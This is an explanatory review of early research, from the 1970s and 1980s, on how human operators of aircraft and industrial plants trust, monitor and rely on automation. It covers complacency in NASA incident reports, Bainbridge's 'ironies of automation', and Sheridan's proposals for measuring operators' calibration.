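# Early research on operators' trust in automation and on complacency

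## What a supervising operator does and why reliance is a choice

Research on trust in automation is the study of how people who supervise automatic machines decide when to leave a job to the machine and when to do it by hand. Engineers and psychologists took up the subject in the 1970s and 1980s, as computers took over the moment-to-moment running of aircraft, power stations and chemical plants. The people who had run these systems, called operators, now mostly watched them work. An operator can err by trusting an automatic controller that has gone wrong or by overriding one that works.

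*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of the field, gives a case of each. The automatic navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected the automatic controllers and so lost part of their benefit. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) studied people running a simulated pasteurizing plant in which disturbances sometimes spoiled manual control. Very few of the operators then switched to automatic control, and the others stayed with manual even when it led to a catastrophic failure. Yet operators did switch to manual when a fault made automatic control impossible. The right choice depended on which part of the plant had failed, so general advice to trust machines more,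 or to trust them less, would not have helped the operators.

### Supervisory control and its five steps

This division of labour is called supervisory control. In February 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the United States government on science and engineering, brought nine specialists together for two days to discuss how to study it. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired the meeting. The workshop's report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), gave the term a strict sense and a loose one. In the strict sense, a person sets the starting conditions for a computer, adjusts it now and then and receives information from it, while the computer closes the control loop by measuring the process through sensors, acting on it and measuring again without waiting for the person. The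 loose sense also includes computers that only condense data for a display, or that turn a general command into detailed actions without feedback.

The word "supervisory" comes from the workplace, where a supervisor gives staff general directions, and the staff work out the details and report back in summary. The simplest example in the 1984 report is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and pushes the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing. In a large plant, one person may supervise many automatic controllers at once and cannot be aware of everything that happens in all of them, so the operator has to rely on them to some extent.

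Sheridan and Hennessy divided the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. When a nuclear power plant restarts after maintenance, for example, the operators first plan which functions the computers will control and under what conditions to shut the plant down. They then instruct the computers by entering the start-up sequence and the set points, which are the temperatures, pressures and other values that the automatic controllers should hold. Once the plant is running, they monitor it, checking that the readings stay where they should and adjusting a set point when a reading drifts.

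Suppose the flow of coolant begins to fall. If the abnormality is extreme, electronic safeguards insert boron rods or inject coolant at high pressure, and the operators take the follow-up actions. If it is milder, the operators must handle it all themselves. They intervene by interrupting the automatic loop, stopping one task and starting another, or working the equipment by hand. Afterwards they learn from what happened. They might conclude that the flow needs closer attention during start-up, for example, and plan the next start accordingly.

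These steps repeat at different speeds. The operator alternates between monitoring and small adjustments at very short intervals, goes from intervening back to giving new instructions after a somewhat longer interval, and applies lessons to the next plan only after a long delay. In *Automation*, a short undated essay, Sheridan later added a sixth function, diagnosing, between monitoring and intervening. The addition is sensible because an operator who sees a wrong reading must work out whether the process, the controller or the gauge is at fault before deciding what to take over.

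### How closely to watch and when to take over

Reliance is something the operator does, either leaving a task to the automation or acting on its output. Some of it is settled in planning, but during a shift the operator decides it mainly by choosing how closely to monitor the automation and when to intervene.

Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, described normal supervision as a search task. The operator knows the set points and the tolerable error around each, and scans many instruments to check that every value is within bounds. With conventional equipment, the operator has almost nothing else to do until something abnormal happens. The operator must then become an active controller again, like a pilot who takes up stick, throttle and rudder after the autopilot fails. Moray considered monitoring and detecting failures to be perhaps the central task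 of the job. He admitted that most of this was extrapolated from other kinds of laboratory work, because hardly anyone had yet studied supervisory control directly.

An operator who looks at one instrument is not looking at the rest, so operators must choose what to check. Trust partly guides that choice. Sheridan and Hennessy expected operators who lacked trust to spend much extra time checking low-level functions. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a doctoral thesis based on the simulated pasteurizer, Lee (1992) reported an experiment in which operators did look more often at automation they did not trust. An operator may thus rely on a controller a little less by checking it more often, without switching it off.

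The 1984 report also describes how operators get the amount of control wrong. If they act too rarely or too weakly, the process can move away from its desired state faster than their corrections bring it back. If they act too often or too forcefully, their own actions make the process unstable. Trust is only one of the reasons Sheridan and Hennessy gave for these errors. Operators may do too little because the system has always done well, but also because they forget to act or want to avoid responsibility for a situation that is too much to cope with. They may do too much because they remember past failures, do not understand what the system will do if left alone, or like to be involved. Where feedback is slow, they may never find out what the right amount of control would have been.

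Researchers in the 1980s described operators who stepped in too seldom or too often, or who failed to watch the automation. Parasuraman and Riley defined the later terms for these problems in 1997, using "misuse" for overreliance on automation and "disuse" for its neglect or underuse.

For some functions the operator has no choice. When certain programmed conditions occur in a nuclear plant, an automatic mechanism drops control rods into the reactor and stops the reaction. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, gave this as an example of an action that must happen instantly and without a human decision, however much the shutdown costs. The designers have made the choice beforehand, and the mechanism's statistical reliability is what matters.

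### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and calibration

The research needs to distinguish several things that people run together in everyday speech, including what an operator expects of a machine and whether the operator uses it. For example, an operator in the nuclear plant might have seen an automatic valve controller stick twice in a month and expect it to stick again. If three alarms sound at once during start-up, the operator might still leave the controller on because there is no time to work the valve by hand.

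The operator's trust, the expectation that the automation will do its job, is low, but reliance is complete because the controller alone is operating the valve. Trustworthiness is how well the controller does its job, regardless of what anyone believes. Calibration is the match between trust and trustworthiness, so if the controller really does stick often, this operator's low trust is well calibrated. Someone with only the plant's records would see a controller left on all morning and could easily conclude that the operator trusted it.

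Lee and See explain such cases by treating trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They borrow a scheme from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. Time, workload and effort can keep an intention from becoming behaviour. They can also produce the opposite case, in which an operator may trust a controller and mean to use it but lack the time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

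Sheridan, in the 2019 article, separated trust from reliance less strictly, defining trust as a propensity to accept vulnerability and use the automation anyway, and allowing actual use to count as a measure of it. By that definition, the operator with the sticking valve could count as trusting. Sheridan distinguished more strictly between a user's trust and a machine's trustworthiness, which he said people often confuse. Counting use as trust has the advantage that a computer can log use, but researchers who do so cannot test whether trust leads to reliance, because their definition of trust already includes reliance.

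Operators' ratings of their trust in automation sometimes don't match how much they use it. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators on a computer task that imitates cockpit work. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators had to track a target, manage resources, monitor a system and handle communications, all at once. They could hand any of the four jobs to automation, which the experimenters had set to be 70 percent accurate in some trials and 90 percent accurate in others.

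The aviators rated their general readiness to trust technology beforehand and their trust in this automation after every trial. Neither rating predicted how long they left it on. Workload was a better predictor of whether they accepted an on-screen prompt to switch to automation, which they were more likely to do when they felt heavily loaded. A sample of 17 is too small to rule out a modest effect of trust, and a mistake in a five-minute simulation has no real consequences. But the result is a good reason to measure trust and reliance separately.

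Trust is poorly calibrated when it is higher than the automation's trustworthiness warrants (overtrust) or lower (distrust). Lee and See add that trust can be too coarse. An operator's trust may change only slightly when a controller's capability changes a lot, or the operator may trust all of a system's modes equally although one works much worse than the others. Even an operator with perfectly calibrated trust must consider whether manual control would be any better before taking over.

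### Bainbridge on the person kept for rare failures

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, argued that manual control may well be worse, partly because of automation. Bainbridge described designers who see the operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to eliminate the role. They automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they cannot think how to automate, which are mostly watching for failures and dealing with them. Better automation fails less often, so the operator gets less practice at handling failures, which is what the job is for.

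Bainbridge described the loss of several kinds of skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly and quickly with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner when taking over. Such an operator also has trouble telling whether an odd response from the plant is due to a fault or to their own clumsy correction. Operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

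Knowledge of the process fades too, since people recall best what they use often. The operator also needs a picture of what the plant is doing right now, which takes time to form. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of the process. An operator called on to rescue an automated plant does not have that time. As evidence that skills fade, Bainbridge offered comparisons of experienced and inexperienced operators but no measurements of operators losing their skill, so the paper is better read as a well-founded warning than as a finding. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automation of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would not have.

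Vigilance research is the study of how well people keep watching for rare signals. Bainbridge concluded from Norman Mackworth's experiments, published in 1950, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Attention can lapse in this way even if the operator doesn't trust the machine, so it is hard to tell from the outside whether an operator who missed a fault had relied on the automation too much or had merely reached the limit of human attention.

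Automatic alarms can monitor the process, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a written log does not guarantee attention either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge thought it a more serious problem that a company installs a computer because it controls the process better than a person, and then asks a person to check its work. If the computer works faster and weighs more factors than the operator can, the operator cannot follow its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

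Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the night crew switched to manual control unless managers stayed on site. Bainbridge took this as a sign of how much skill matters to the people who have it. In Bainbridge's view, monitoring is dull but responsible work that gives operators no chance to acquire or keep the skills the responsibility demands. Someone who knew only that the crew had switched to manual control might have concluded that they distrusted the automation.

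Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast a failure unfolds. If it takes a few seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. Where engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge held that they should not build the plant. If the process can wait several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. For failures in between, heavily practised responses may give the operator more time. To keep up their skills, operators could run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Bainbridge warned against keeping operators alert by making the computer fail more often, because they would stop trusting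 it. The most successful automated systems hardly ever need a person to step in, so they may need the greatest investment in operator training.

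## Complacency in incident reports and the first monitoring studies, 1973 to 1982

Pilots and safety researchers described the trouble with monitoring well before Bainbridge's 1983 paper, and one word they used for it was "complacency". Researchers found the word in reports of flights on which something had gone wrong. In November 1973, a small group of professional pilots, flight surgeons, psychologists and engineers began meeting under the auspices of NASA's Ames Research Center in California to work out how to study such events. They thought "pilot error" was a poor explanation for an accident because it doesn't explain why the pilot made the error.

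Barnhart, Billings and colleagues (1975) set out the group's method in *A Method for the Study of Human Factors in Aircraft Operations*. An interviewer first reconstructs the sequence of events with the pilot's help. For each person involved, the analyst then asks what information was available, which parts the person noticed and used, what they decided, and whether their actions matched the decision. Finally, the analyst classifies each circumstance as "enabling" if the error probably would not have happened without it, or "associated" if it was present and relevant but probably not essential.

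If a captain descends through the assigned altitude while answering a question about fuel late in a long flight, an analyst might class the question as an enabling factor and the captain's tiredness as an associated factor. Barnhart and colleagues admitted that this classification is a matter of judgement. They also said that past incidents can show only that a factor and an error occur together, not that one causes the other. The same limit applies to any claim that complacency caused an incident.

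### NASA's reporting system and its definition

On April 15, 1976, NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System to anyone who had seen or taken part in something they believed threatened flight safety. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted such reports but could also punish the people who sent them. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains that the FAA therefore asked NASA, which could not punish reporters, to design the system and receive the reports. NASA's staff removed the reporter's name before filing a report, and the FAA offered a limited waiver of disciplinary action for violations.

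*NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) records 1,464 reports in the first three months, 1,407 of them relevant to safety. Pilots and other aircrew sent 62 percent of a sample of these reports, and air traffic controllers sent 34 percent. About 99 percent of reporters identified themselves well enough for NASA to contact them again, and staff did so in over 150 cases.

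The reporting system defined complacency as "self-satisfaction" that may result in "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption ..." (quoted in Gawron, 2019, *Nothing Can Go Wrong*). Researchers usually date this definition to 1976, although Billings and colleagues did not define the term in the reporting system's first quarterly report. The definition combines a feeling (self-satisfaction), a belief (that the monitored system is working) and a lapse (failing to watch it). An analyst can often establish the lapse from a pilot's report but has to infer the feeling. The analyst also needs some idea of how much checking would have been enough before calling the belief unjustified.

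One of the first reports describes a five-minute failure of the radar data processing at Miami's air traffic control center on May 16, 1976. The indicator that should have shown that the displays had frozen also failed, so the displays looked normal. A controller who kept believing the display would have been wrong about the state of the system, but the belief would not have been "unjustified", because nothing on the screen gave a reason for doubt.

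### One count of complacency in 32 incidents

Billings and colleagues planned to study the human problems of increasing automation. Two years later, NASA (1978) published an analysis of reports about one automatic aid, the altitude alert. The crew sets the altitude that a controller has assigned, and the device signals with a sound and a light as the aircraft approaches that altitude. It warns the crew again if the aircraft strays from it. The analysts examined 32 cases in which an aircraft had flown at the wrong altitude.

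The crew missed an alert in 20 of these 32 cases. In ten others they had not set the device or had set it wrongly, and in the remaining two the device may have malfunctioned or the aircraft did not have one. The analysts also listed 55 associated factors, including distraction 13 times, poor crew coordination 11 times and complacency once. When they added the cases in which it was the main reason for missing the alert, distraction played a part in 23 of the 32.

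The single count probably understates how often crews had assumed that the equipment was maintaining their altitude. For example, an Air Force Reserve crew was flying a C-130 transport on autopilot at 18,000 feet when a controller in Houston asked them to verify their altitude. They found that they were at 17,000 feet and still descending slowly. The aircraft had no altitude alert. The pilot who reported the incident explained that after an autopilot has performed perfectly for several hours, pilots tend to stop including altitude in their regular scan of the instruments. This closely fits the definition of complacency, except that the report shows no sign of self-satisfaction.

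Complacency explains other cases poorly. A pilot on short routes estimated that each pilot in the operation heard the altitude alert about 360 times a month, because it sounded during every normal approach to an altitude as well as when something was wrong. Another crew heard it as they descended through their assigned altitude and at first took it for the usual signal that they were getting close. They misread the warning because they had heard the same sound so often in normal flight, not because they had stopped paying attention.

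NASA concluded that the alert had made crews less aware of their altitude. The alert's designers had meant it as a backup, but crews had come to use it as a primary aid. NASA expected the same to happen with most such devices if they work reliably. Several pilots described this change in themselves, so the conclusion is plausible, but 32 reports cannot establish it. The analysts did not compare these crews with similar crews without the alert, and they did not know on how many flights the alert had prevented an error.

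The alert first drew attention to the wrong altitude in only one of the 32 cases, while air traffic controllers noticed it first in 18. These reports cannot show how often the alert works, because a pilot who hears it and levels off in time has nothing to report.

Voluntary reports are good evidence that a certain kind of event happens and of how it unfolds, and they can lead to repairs. In its first quarter the reporting system sent out 130 bulletins about possible hazards, mostly to the FAA. Of the 108 replies, 70 described action that was planned, under way or completed. Another 12 said the information was insufficient or apparently wrong, and 15 said a study had found no problem. But NASA did not verify the reports, and nobody knew how many similar events had gone unreported, so the number of reports can't be used to work out how often such events happened.

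Complacency is especially hard to count from incident reports. A crew that never notices its own lapse cannot report it, and a pilot may find it easier to write "distracted" than "complacent". Cheaney and Billings, in *Application of the Epidemiological Model in Studying Human Error in Aviation*, traced part of the reporting system's design to epidemiology, the study of how diseases spread through populations. Incident reports have the same limitation as medical case histories, which can show a doctor what a disease looks like but usually can't establish its cause without information about people who stayed healthy.

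Distraction was also prominent in incidents that did not involve the altitude alert. Gawron describes a later analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 of the reporting system's incidents from 1986 to 1992. They found that the main problem was failure to monitor, most often because of distraction by another task. They counted overreliance on automation separately.

### Wiener and Curry on automated cockpits

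Earl Wiener, of the University of Miami, and Renwick Curry, of Ames, considered the problem as one of cockpit design rather than individual incidents. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980) argued that engineers could now automate many of a pilot's tasks and needed to ask whether they should. They did not accept that automation would eliminate human error.

They took four examples of trouble with automatic equipment from a cockpit newsletter. In one, the device that levels an aircraft at a chosen altitude malfunctioned, and the pilots did not notice that they had descended too far. In another, the aircraft slowed almost to a stall before anyone noticed. In the other two, the pilots noticed the problem but were slow to act. One watched the autopilot pitch the nose down during an approach and did not react until the aircraft was dangerously low. The other saw at once that the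 autopilot was turning the wrong way, but let the aircraft turn more than 45 degrees before intervening. Closer monitoring might have helped the first two crews, but the last two pilots already knew about the fault.

Wiener and Curry described a failure to monitor that ended in the crash of an Eastern Airlines flight to Miami in December 1972. On a clear night, a light that should have confirmed that the landing gear was safe did not come on. The crew flew west at 2,000 feet on autopilot while the captain and first officer took out the bulb and struggled to put it back. The autopilot disengaged without their noticing, and the aircraft went into a slow descending spiral. An altitude alert sounded, and a radar operator who saw the descent made an ambiguous inquiry, but the crew flew into the Everglades without realising that they had lost altitude.

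This crew may have been complacent, since they left the altitude to the autopilot without checking it. But they were also busy with another problem, and Gawron gives the same crash as an example of distraction by a task. Wiener and Curry also pointed out that autopilots tend to fail "gracefully". The aircraft departs from its path so gently that the crew may not notice until it is far out of limits.

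#### The chart of control and monitoring

Wiener and Curry counted alarms as automation too, because an alarm takes over monitoring. They drew a chart with the automation of control on one axis and the automation of monitoring on the other, each running from manual to automatic. They expected high workload and fatigue where both were manual, and boredom, complacency and an erosion of competence where both were automatic.

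The two axes are independent. A pilot who flies by hand with a ground-proximity alarm switched on has manual control and partly automatic monitoring, while a pilot who watches the autopilot land the aircraft has automatic control and manual monitoring. The second arrangement is the usual one in supervisory control. The C-130 crew were in much the same position, with an autopilot flying and no device to warn them about their altitude, and the pilot's scan still lapsed. The chart puts complacency in the corner where machines do both jobs, but a crew can also become lax when they know that no device is monitoring their altitude.

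The chart shows expectations rather than measurements. Wiener and Curry's evidence that automation changes pilots' attitudes came mainly from a flight training manager's letter. First officers, who fly as second in command, were moving from the highly automated L-1011 to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains. The manager had noticed "inactivity or complacency" even in conscientious, above-average officers who had spent as little as eight or nine months on the L-1011. The airline had doubled their allotted training time on the route.

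Doubling the training was expensive, which suggests that the airline took the problem seriously. Still, the letter gives one manager's impression, with no measurements and no comparison group. An officer who seems inactive in an unfamiliar cockpit may be rusty rather than complacent. Other trainers had told Wiener and Curry that pilots who used automatic equipment extensively lost some of their manual skill. Those trainers believed they had solved the problem by asking copilots to switch off the automatic systems for a while before changing aircraft. Many crew members already did this on their own to keep up their flying skills. Bainbridge later recommended a similar practice, a short period of manual control in each shift.

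#### The conjecture about intermediate reliability

Wiener and Curry also asked how a machine's reliability affects the person who supervises it. They reasoned that if equipment is very unreliable, operators expect it to malfunction and become good at dealing with it. If it is very reliable, operators rarely need to detect a failure. Wiener and Curry suspected that an intermediate level might be "quite insidious". The equipment would work well enough to seem highly reliable, and the operator might be unable to handle a failure when it came.

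An invented example shows how a moderately reliable device can lead to more missed failures than either a worse or a better one. Suppose one device fails 100 times a year, and its operators, who expect trouble, miss 1 percent of the failures, or one a year. A better device fails only ten times a year, but its operators have relaxed and miss half of the failures, or five a year. An excellent device fails once in ten years, so even if its operators miss every failure, they miss only one a decade.

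Operators of the excellent device are still the worst at catching any particular failure. Bainbridge's argument that better automation gives operators less practice concerns this second measure. Intermediate reliability poses no special danger here, because operators just become less likely to catch a given failure as the machine improves. Wiener and Curry did not separate the two measures or say what range they meant by "intermediate". They called the idea plausible but offered no data for it, and experimenters began to test how reliability affects monitoring only about a decade later.

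### Detecting failures by hand and by watching

Wiener and Curry also asked when a person detects failures better as a monitor and when as an active controller. Experiments gave conflicting results. Young, and later Kessel and Wickens (1982), found that people who controlled a simulated system by hand detected failures better than people who watched an automatic controller run it. Ephrath and colleagues studied pilots making simulated instrument landings and found that those who monitored detected failures better.

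The tasks differed in whether they favoured people who steered by hand or people who only watched. Someone steering by hand feels the control move and knows what each movement should do, so they can easily notice a change in how the system responds, while someone who only watches has to infer the change from the display. But steering takes attention, so in a demanding landing a pilot who has handed it over has more time to look at the other instruments. A pilot who is still steering may also correct the early effects of a fault without realising there is one.

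A monitor who is not complacent may still miss a failure, either because of the limits of attention that Bainbridge described or because watching can give fewer clues than steering.

Wiener and Curry also doubted that older research on vigilance was enough to determine how well pilots monitor. Most of it dealt with simple perception, such as detecting a light, whereas a pilot often has to combine several readings to see that anything is wrong. They gave the example of an aircraft flying at 200 miles an hour, 100 miles from its destination, and burning 100 gallons of fuel an hour. It needs half an hour and 50 gallons to get there. If only 40 gallons remain, it cannot reach its destination, but each gauge may show an ordinary value, so a pilot who looks at every gauge on time could still miss the problem by not doing the sum.

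Wiener and Curry also had reservations about the common saying that people are poor monitors. People are better than any automatic device at noticing some things, such as a colleague who has fallen ill or is behaving strangely. The two researchers thought pilots had difficulty mainly because they had to monitor many systems while doing other work. Adding alarms did not necessarily help. The Boeing 707 had 188 warnings and caution alerts and the Boeing 747 had 455, and one fault could set off many of them at once.

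They therefore wrote guidelines for designers as well as pilots. They wrote that monitoring is a necessary part of the job, but that pilots will generally put it second to a task that an event has made urgent. They advised designers to keep peak workload low enough to leave time for monitoring, and to make automatic systems easy enough to understand that operators can tell when a system is working improperly. They also said that airlines should train and motivate crews to monitor, and should evaluate how well the crews do it.

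Most of this still needed testing. NASA and the aviation industry held a workshop on whether functions that pilots had performed by hand should always be automated. Its report, *Human Factors of Flight-deck Automation* (Boehm-Davis, Curry and colleagues, 1981), listed questions for research.

### Wiener's doubt about the word

In 1981 Wiener gave a paper titled "Complacency: is the term useful for air safety?" at a Flight Safety Foundation seminar. A passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency* attributes complacency to things that should prevent accidents, such as experience, training and knowledge. According to the passage, complacent crews hurry through checklists, watch their instruments less closely, neglect navigational aids and take shortcuts.

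Training and experience cannot show which airline crews are complacent, because every crew has both, although experienced crews do have more reason to expect that a flight will go well. Investigators would have to identify the complacent crews by their skipped checklists and unwatched instruments, which are the lapses that complacency is supposed to explain. An investigator who attributes such a lapse to complacency has therefore only renamed it. Critics raised this objection again after 2000.

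The term was useful only if researchers could identify complacency separately from the error that followed it. They would have to record how often a crew checked an instrument and decide how often a careful crew with the same workload would have checked it. Incident reports and crash recordings rarely make this possible. The cockpit recorder from the Everglades flight picked up the altitude alert, but it could not show how often anyone had looked at the altimeter.

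## Sheridan's case for studying trust, 1975 to 1988

Wiener objected to the word "complacency" because investigators inferred it from the error it was supposed to explain. Trust looked easier to study, because a researcher can ask operators how well they expect a controller to work before anything goes wrong, and then watch what they do. Thomas Sheridan made the best-known early case for studying trust.

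In a later review, Lee and See credit Sheridan with arguing that trust may affect how people deal with automation just as it affects how they deal with each other. They cite both his 1975 conference paper, *Considerations in Modeling the Human Supervisory Controller*, and the 1984 workshop report for this sentence, so it is unclear how much of the argument he had already made in 1975. The 1984 report does not list the 1975 paper in its references. Lee and See also cite a 1973 laboratory study by Halprin, Johnson and Thornburry as evidence that trust is a meaningful way to describe how people deal with automation. Sheridan was therefore probably not the first to apply the idea of trust to automation, but by 1984 he and his colleagues had made it a topic for research.

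### A workshop with other questions to answer

The nine specialists met in Sarasota, Florida, in February 1983 to discuss how to run experiments on supervisory control that would produce useful models, and what the designers of such systems needed from researchers. They did not meet to discuss trust, but the report includes a passage on it. Each specialist wrote a short paper beforehand, and Sheridan and Hennessy merged these papers with the discussions, so nobody can tell from the report who contributed that passage.

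Several members had worked on related problems. Neville Moray, then at the University of Toronto, had described monitoring as a search task, and Renwick Curry had studied automated cockpits with Wiener. Baruch Fischhoff studied how people judge probabilities. Moray later supervised and co-wrote much of the experimental work on trust.

The passage on trust is less than two pages long, but the report's summary lists trust among the main concepts of supervisory control, along with hierarchy and the setting and seeking of goals.

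### The claims about trust

Nobody can inspect every part of a plant during an emergency, so operators have to judge from limited information whether the automatic controllers will carry out a command. The workshop's members started from this limit and held that operators act on how trustworthy the system seems, not on how trustworthy it is.

This is nearly true by definition, since people can act only on what they believe. But in practice it means that engineers who repair an unreliable controller should not expect operators to use it more until the operators have had a chance to notice the improvement.

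The members thought that if operators spent enough extra time checking a system they distrusted, they would prefer to do the task themselves and would be more efficient doing so. Suppose an operator needs 24 minutes to set 12 valves by hand, and a computer sets them in two. An operator who trusts the computer saves 22 minutes. One who spends a minute checking each valve saves only ten. One who spends two minutes on each valve takes 26 minutes in all, so the checking makes using the computer slower than setting the valves by hand.

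The members also divided trust into two dimensions. One is whether the operator can predict the consequences of an action, and the other is whether those consequences are desirable. Operators would rather be able to predict trouble they can't avoid. For example, a pump that always stops when the water gets too hot is a nuisance, but an operator can plan around it. A pump that stops at random may be harder to work with even if it stops less often. If trust is the expectation that a machine will do its job, the operator does not trust the first pump when the water is too hot, but can still supervise it well. The members did not say how the two dimensions combine, so it is unclear from their account which pump an operator would trust more.

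They gave examples of the questions operators ask, such as whether they can believe a warning indicator, whether an emergency system will work when needed, whether they can push the plant a little further, and what will happen if maintenance is late. These questions concern both how a system performs and how accurately it reports its own performance. An operator may trust a controller but not the gauge that displays its output, and a single rating of trust would not show the difference.

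The members expected a measure of trust, such as whether an operator diagnoses situations as emergencies, to help predict how the operator would perform. If an operator's trust were consistently too high or too low, better diagnostic displays or training might correct it.

Calling an emergency is a doubtful measure of trust, however, because an operator might do it out of general caution, or because managers don't mind an unnecessary shutdown, rather than out of distrust. Asking operators directly avoids this problem, but their answers don't always predict what they do, as Ranes and colleagues found with Army aviators.

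Finally, the members thought that operators' trust should become more appropriate over time if the system gives reasonable feedback. Where it does not, designers should make the system's performance easier to see. That improvement in trust is plausible for equipment that operators see working every day. But an operator may watch a valve move thousands of times and never see the emergency cooling system run, so experience would improve their judgement of the valve but not of the cooling system.

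### Transparency and the novices who chose the computer

In the report, a system is transparent if its displays let users see how it works and so understand their situation correctly. The members warned that people would not necessarily trust a transparent system more. They did not explain why, but one reason is that a clear view of a bad controller should make an operator trust it less. That would be a success for the display, because the operator's trust would better match the controller's trustworthiness.

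Transparency can also give operators more detail than they can cope with. They then need a summary, which leaves out some of the detail. The members suggested letting operators choose between displays that show the details of the task and displays on which a computer condenses them. In the second case, the computer has to be what the members called "an honest and trustworthy broker".

The members saw a further reason for letting operators see how a computer reaches its conclusions. When a computer recommends an answer, the person in charge may feel forced either to find grounds for rejecting it or to give up responsibility for the decision. If wrongly overriding the computer would have very serious consequences, the operator may never dare to override it. The problem is worse when the operator cannot find out what the answer is based on. The members therefore suggested that computers should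 do less to recommend solutions and more to help people work them out. A transparent system might thus improve operators' decisions even if it left their trust unchanged.

The other complication concerned novices, whom the members expected to distrust a new system. They thought this distrust was usually appropriate, partly because novices are unreliable themselves. That reasoning is incomplete, because novices who may misunderstand a machine have grounds for caution but also have a reason to use it if they would do the task badly by hand. The choice depends on how operators compare the machine's ability with their own, which Lee and Moray later studied.

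In a 1982 master's thesis at Sheridan's institution, W. T. Wood offered fairly inexperienced operators a computer algorithm that would do a task for them. Contrary to expectation, they sometimes chose the computer even though readily available evidence showed that they could do the task better and faster themselves.

These novices relied on the computer too much, but that doesn't mean they trusted it too much. They may have known how good the algorithm was and underestimated their own ability. Since the thesis dealt with people who had several tasks at once, the novices may also have given the computer one task to make time for another. The members cited Wood as conflicting evidence about transparency and trust, but the result, as they described it, is more relevant to their claim about novices.

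In the passage on trust, the members cited only one study, Wood's thesis. They did not cite the existing psychological research on trust between people, which Muir would soon draw on. The rest of the passage described what experienced researchers expected. The members presented the subject as work still to be done, and called for research on the proper criteria for trust as a step towards a theory.

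The workshop's members also thought that only experienced operators would show "real" supervisory behaviour, and that it was very hard to justify using college sophomores to study decision making. Stassen, a Dutch engineer at the workshop, estimated that a person typically needs at least 100 to 400 hours of experience to develop the usual strategies for controlling a complex system. The members considered laboratory results inconclusive until confirmed on real systems or full-scale simulators. By these standards, a thesis on relatively inexperienced operators could suggest a problem but not establish how trained plant operators behave.

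### Scoring operators like weather forecasters

Elsewhere in the report, the members proposed a way to find out how well operators understand a system. A researcher would ask them for the probability of each possible response to each possible action, then compare their answers with what happened. An operator who made many confident but wrong predictions would be overconfident and need better training or information. The researcher could also show operators their results. The United States Weather Service had collected such forecasts for about 15 years and given its forecasters modest feedback on them.

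The members proposed this as a test of an operator's mental model, their internal picture of how the system works. It can also test trust, because trust here means something close to the probability that a controller will do its job. The members did not specify a scoring rule. Meteorologists often use the Brier score, for which lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

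Suppose an automatic valve receives 100 commands to close. It closes on 76 of the 80 commands given when the pipe is warm, but on only four of the 20 given when the pipe is cold. Before each command, three operators predict whether the valve will close.

| Operator | Forecast that the valve will close | Closings expected | Closings observed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% every time | 95 | 80 | 0.18 |
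| B | 80% every time | 80 | 80 | 0.16 |
| C | 95% when warm, 20% when cold | 80 | 80 | 0.07 |

Operator B's score is 0.8 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.16. Operator A trusts the valve too much. Operators B and C both trust it the right amount on average, but only C knows when to watch for sticking. Comparing only the expected and observed totals would show no difference between B and C, although C would be the better supervisor in winter.

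Sheridan's 1984 report for the Office of Naval Research, *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, offered formulas for part of this comparison. He separated knowledge, by which he meant how specific a person's expectation is, from calibration, which is how well the expectation matches the truth or what another person or a computer expects. An operator who is certain which of four equally likely states a plant is in has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of knowledge, even if the operator is wrong.

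One of Sheridan's two measures of poor calibration is a version of the chi-square statistic:

C = Σ (p − q)² / p

Here p is the probability the operator assigns to an outcome, q is the reference probability, and the sum covers all possible outcomes. A perfectly calibrated operator scores zero. Operator A gives the valve a 95 percent chance of closing and a 5 percent chance of sticking, but the true rates are 80 and 20 percent. A's score is 0.15²/0.95 + 0.15²/0.05, or about 0.47. A distrustful operator who gives the valve a 65 percent chance of closing is also wrong by 15 percentage points but scores only about 0.10.

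The formula penalises this overtrust nearly five times as heavily as the equal amount of distrust, because operator A assigned such a low probability to a failure that happened quite often. An operator who considered sticking impossible would have an infinite score. Sheridan thought this made sense, because under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, no amount of evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero.

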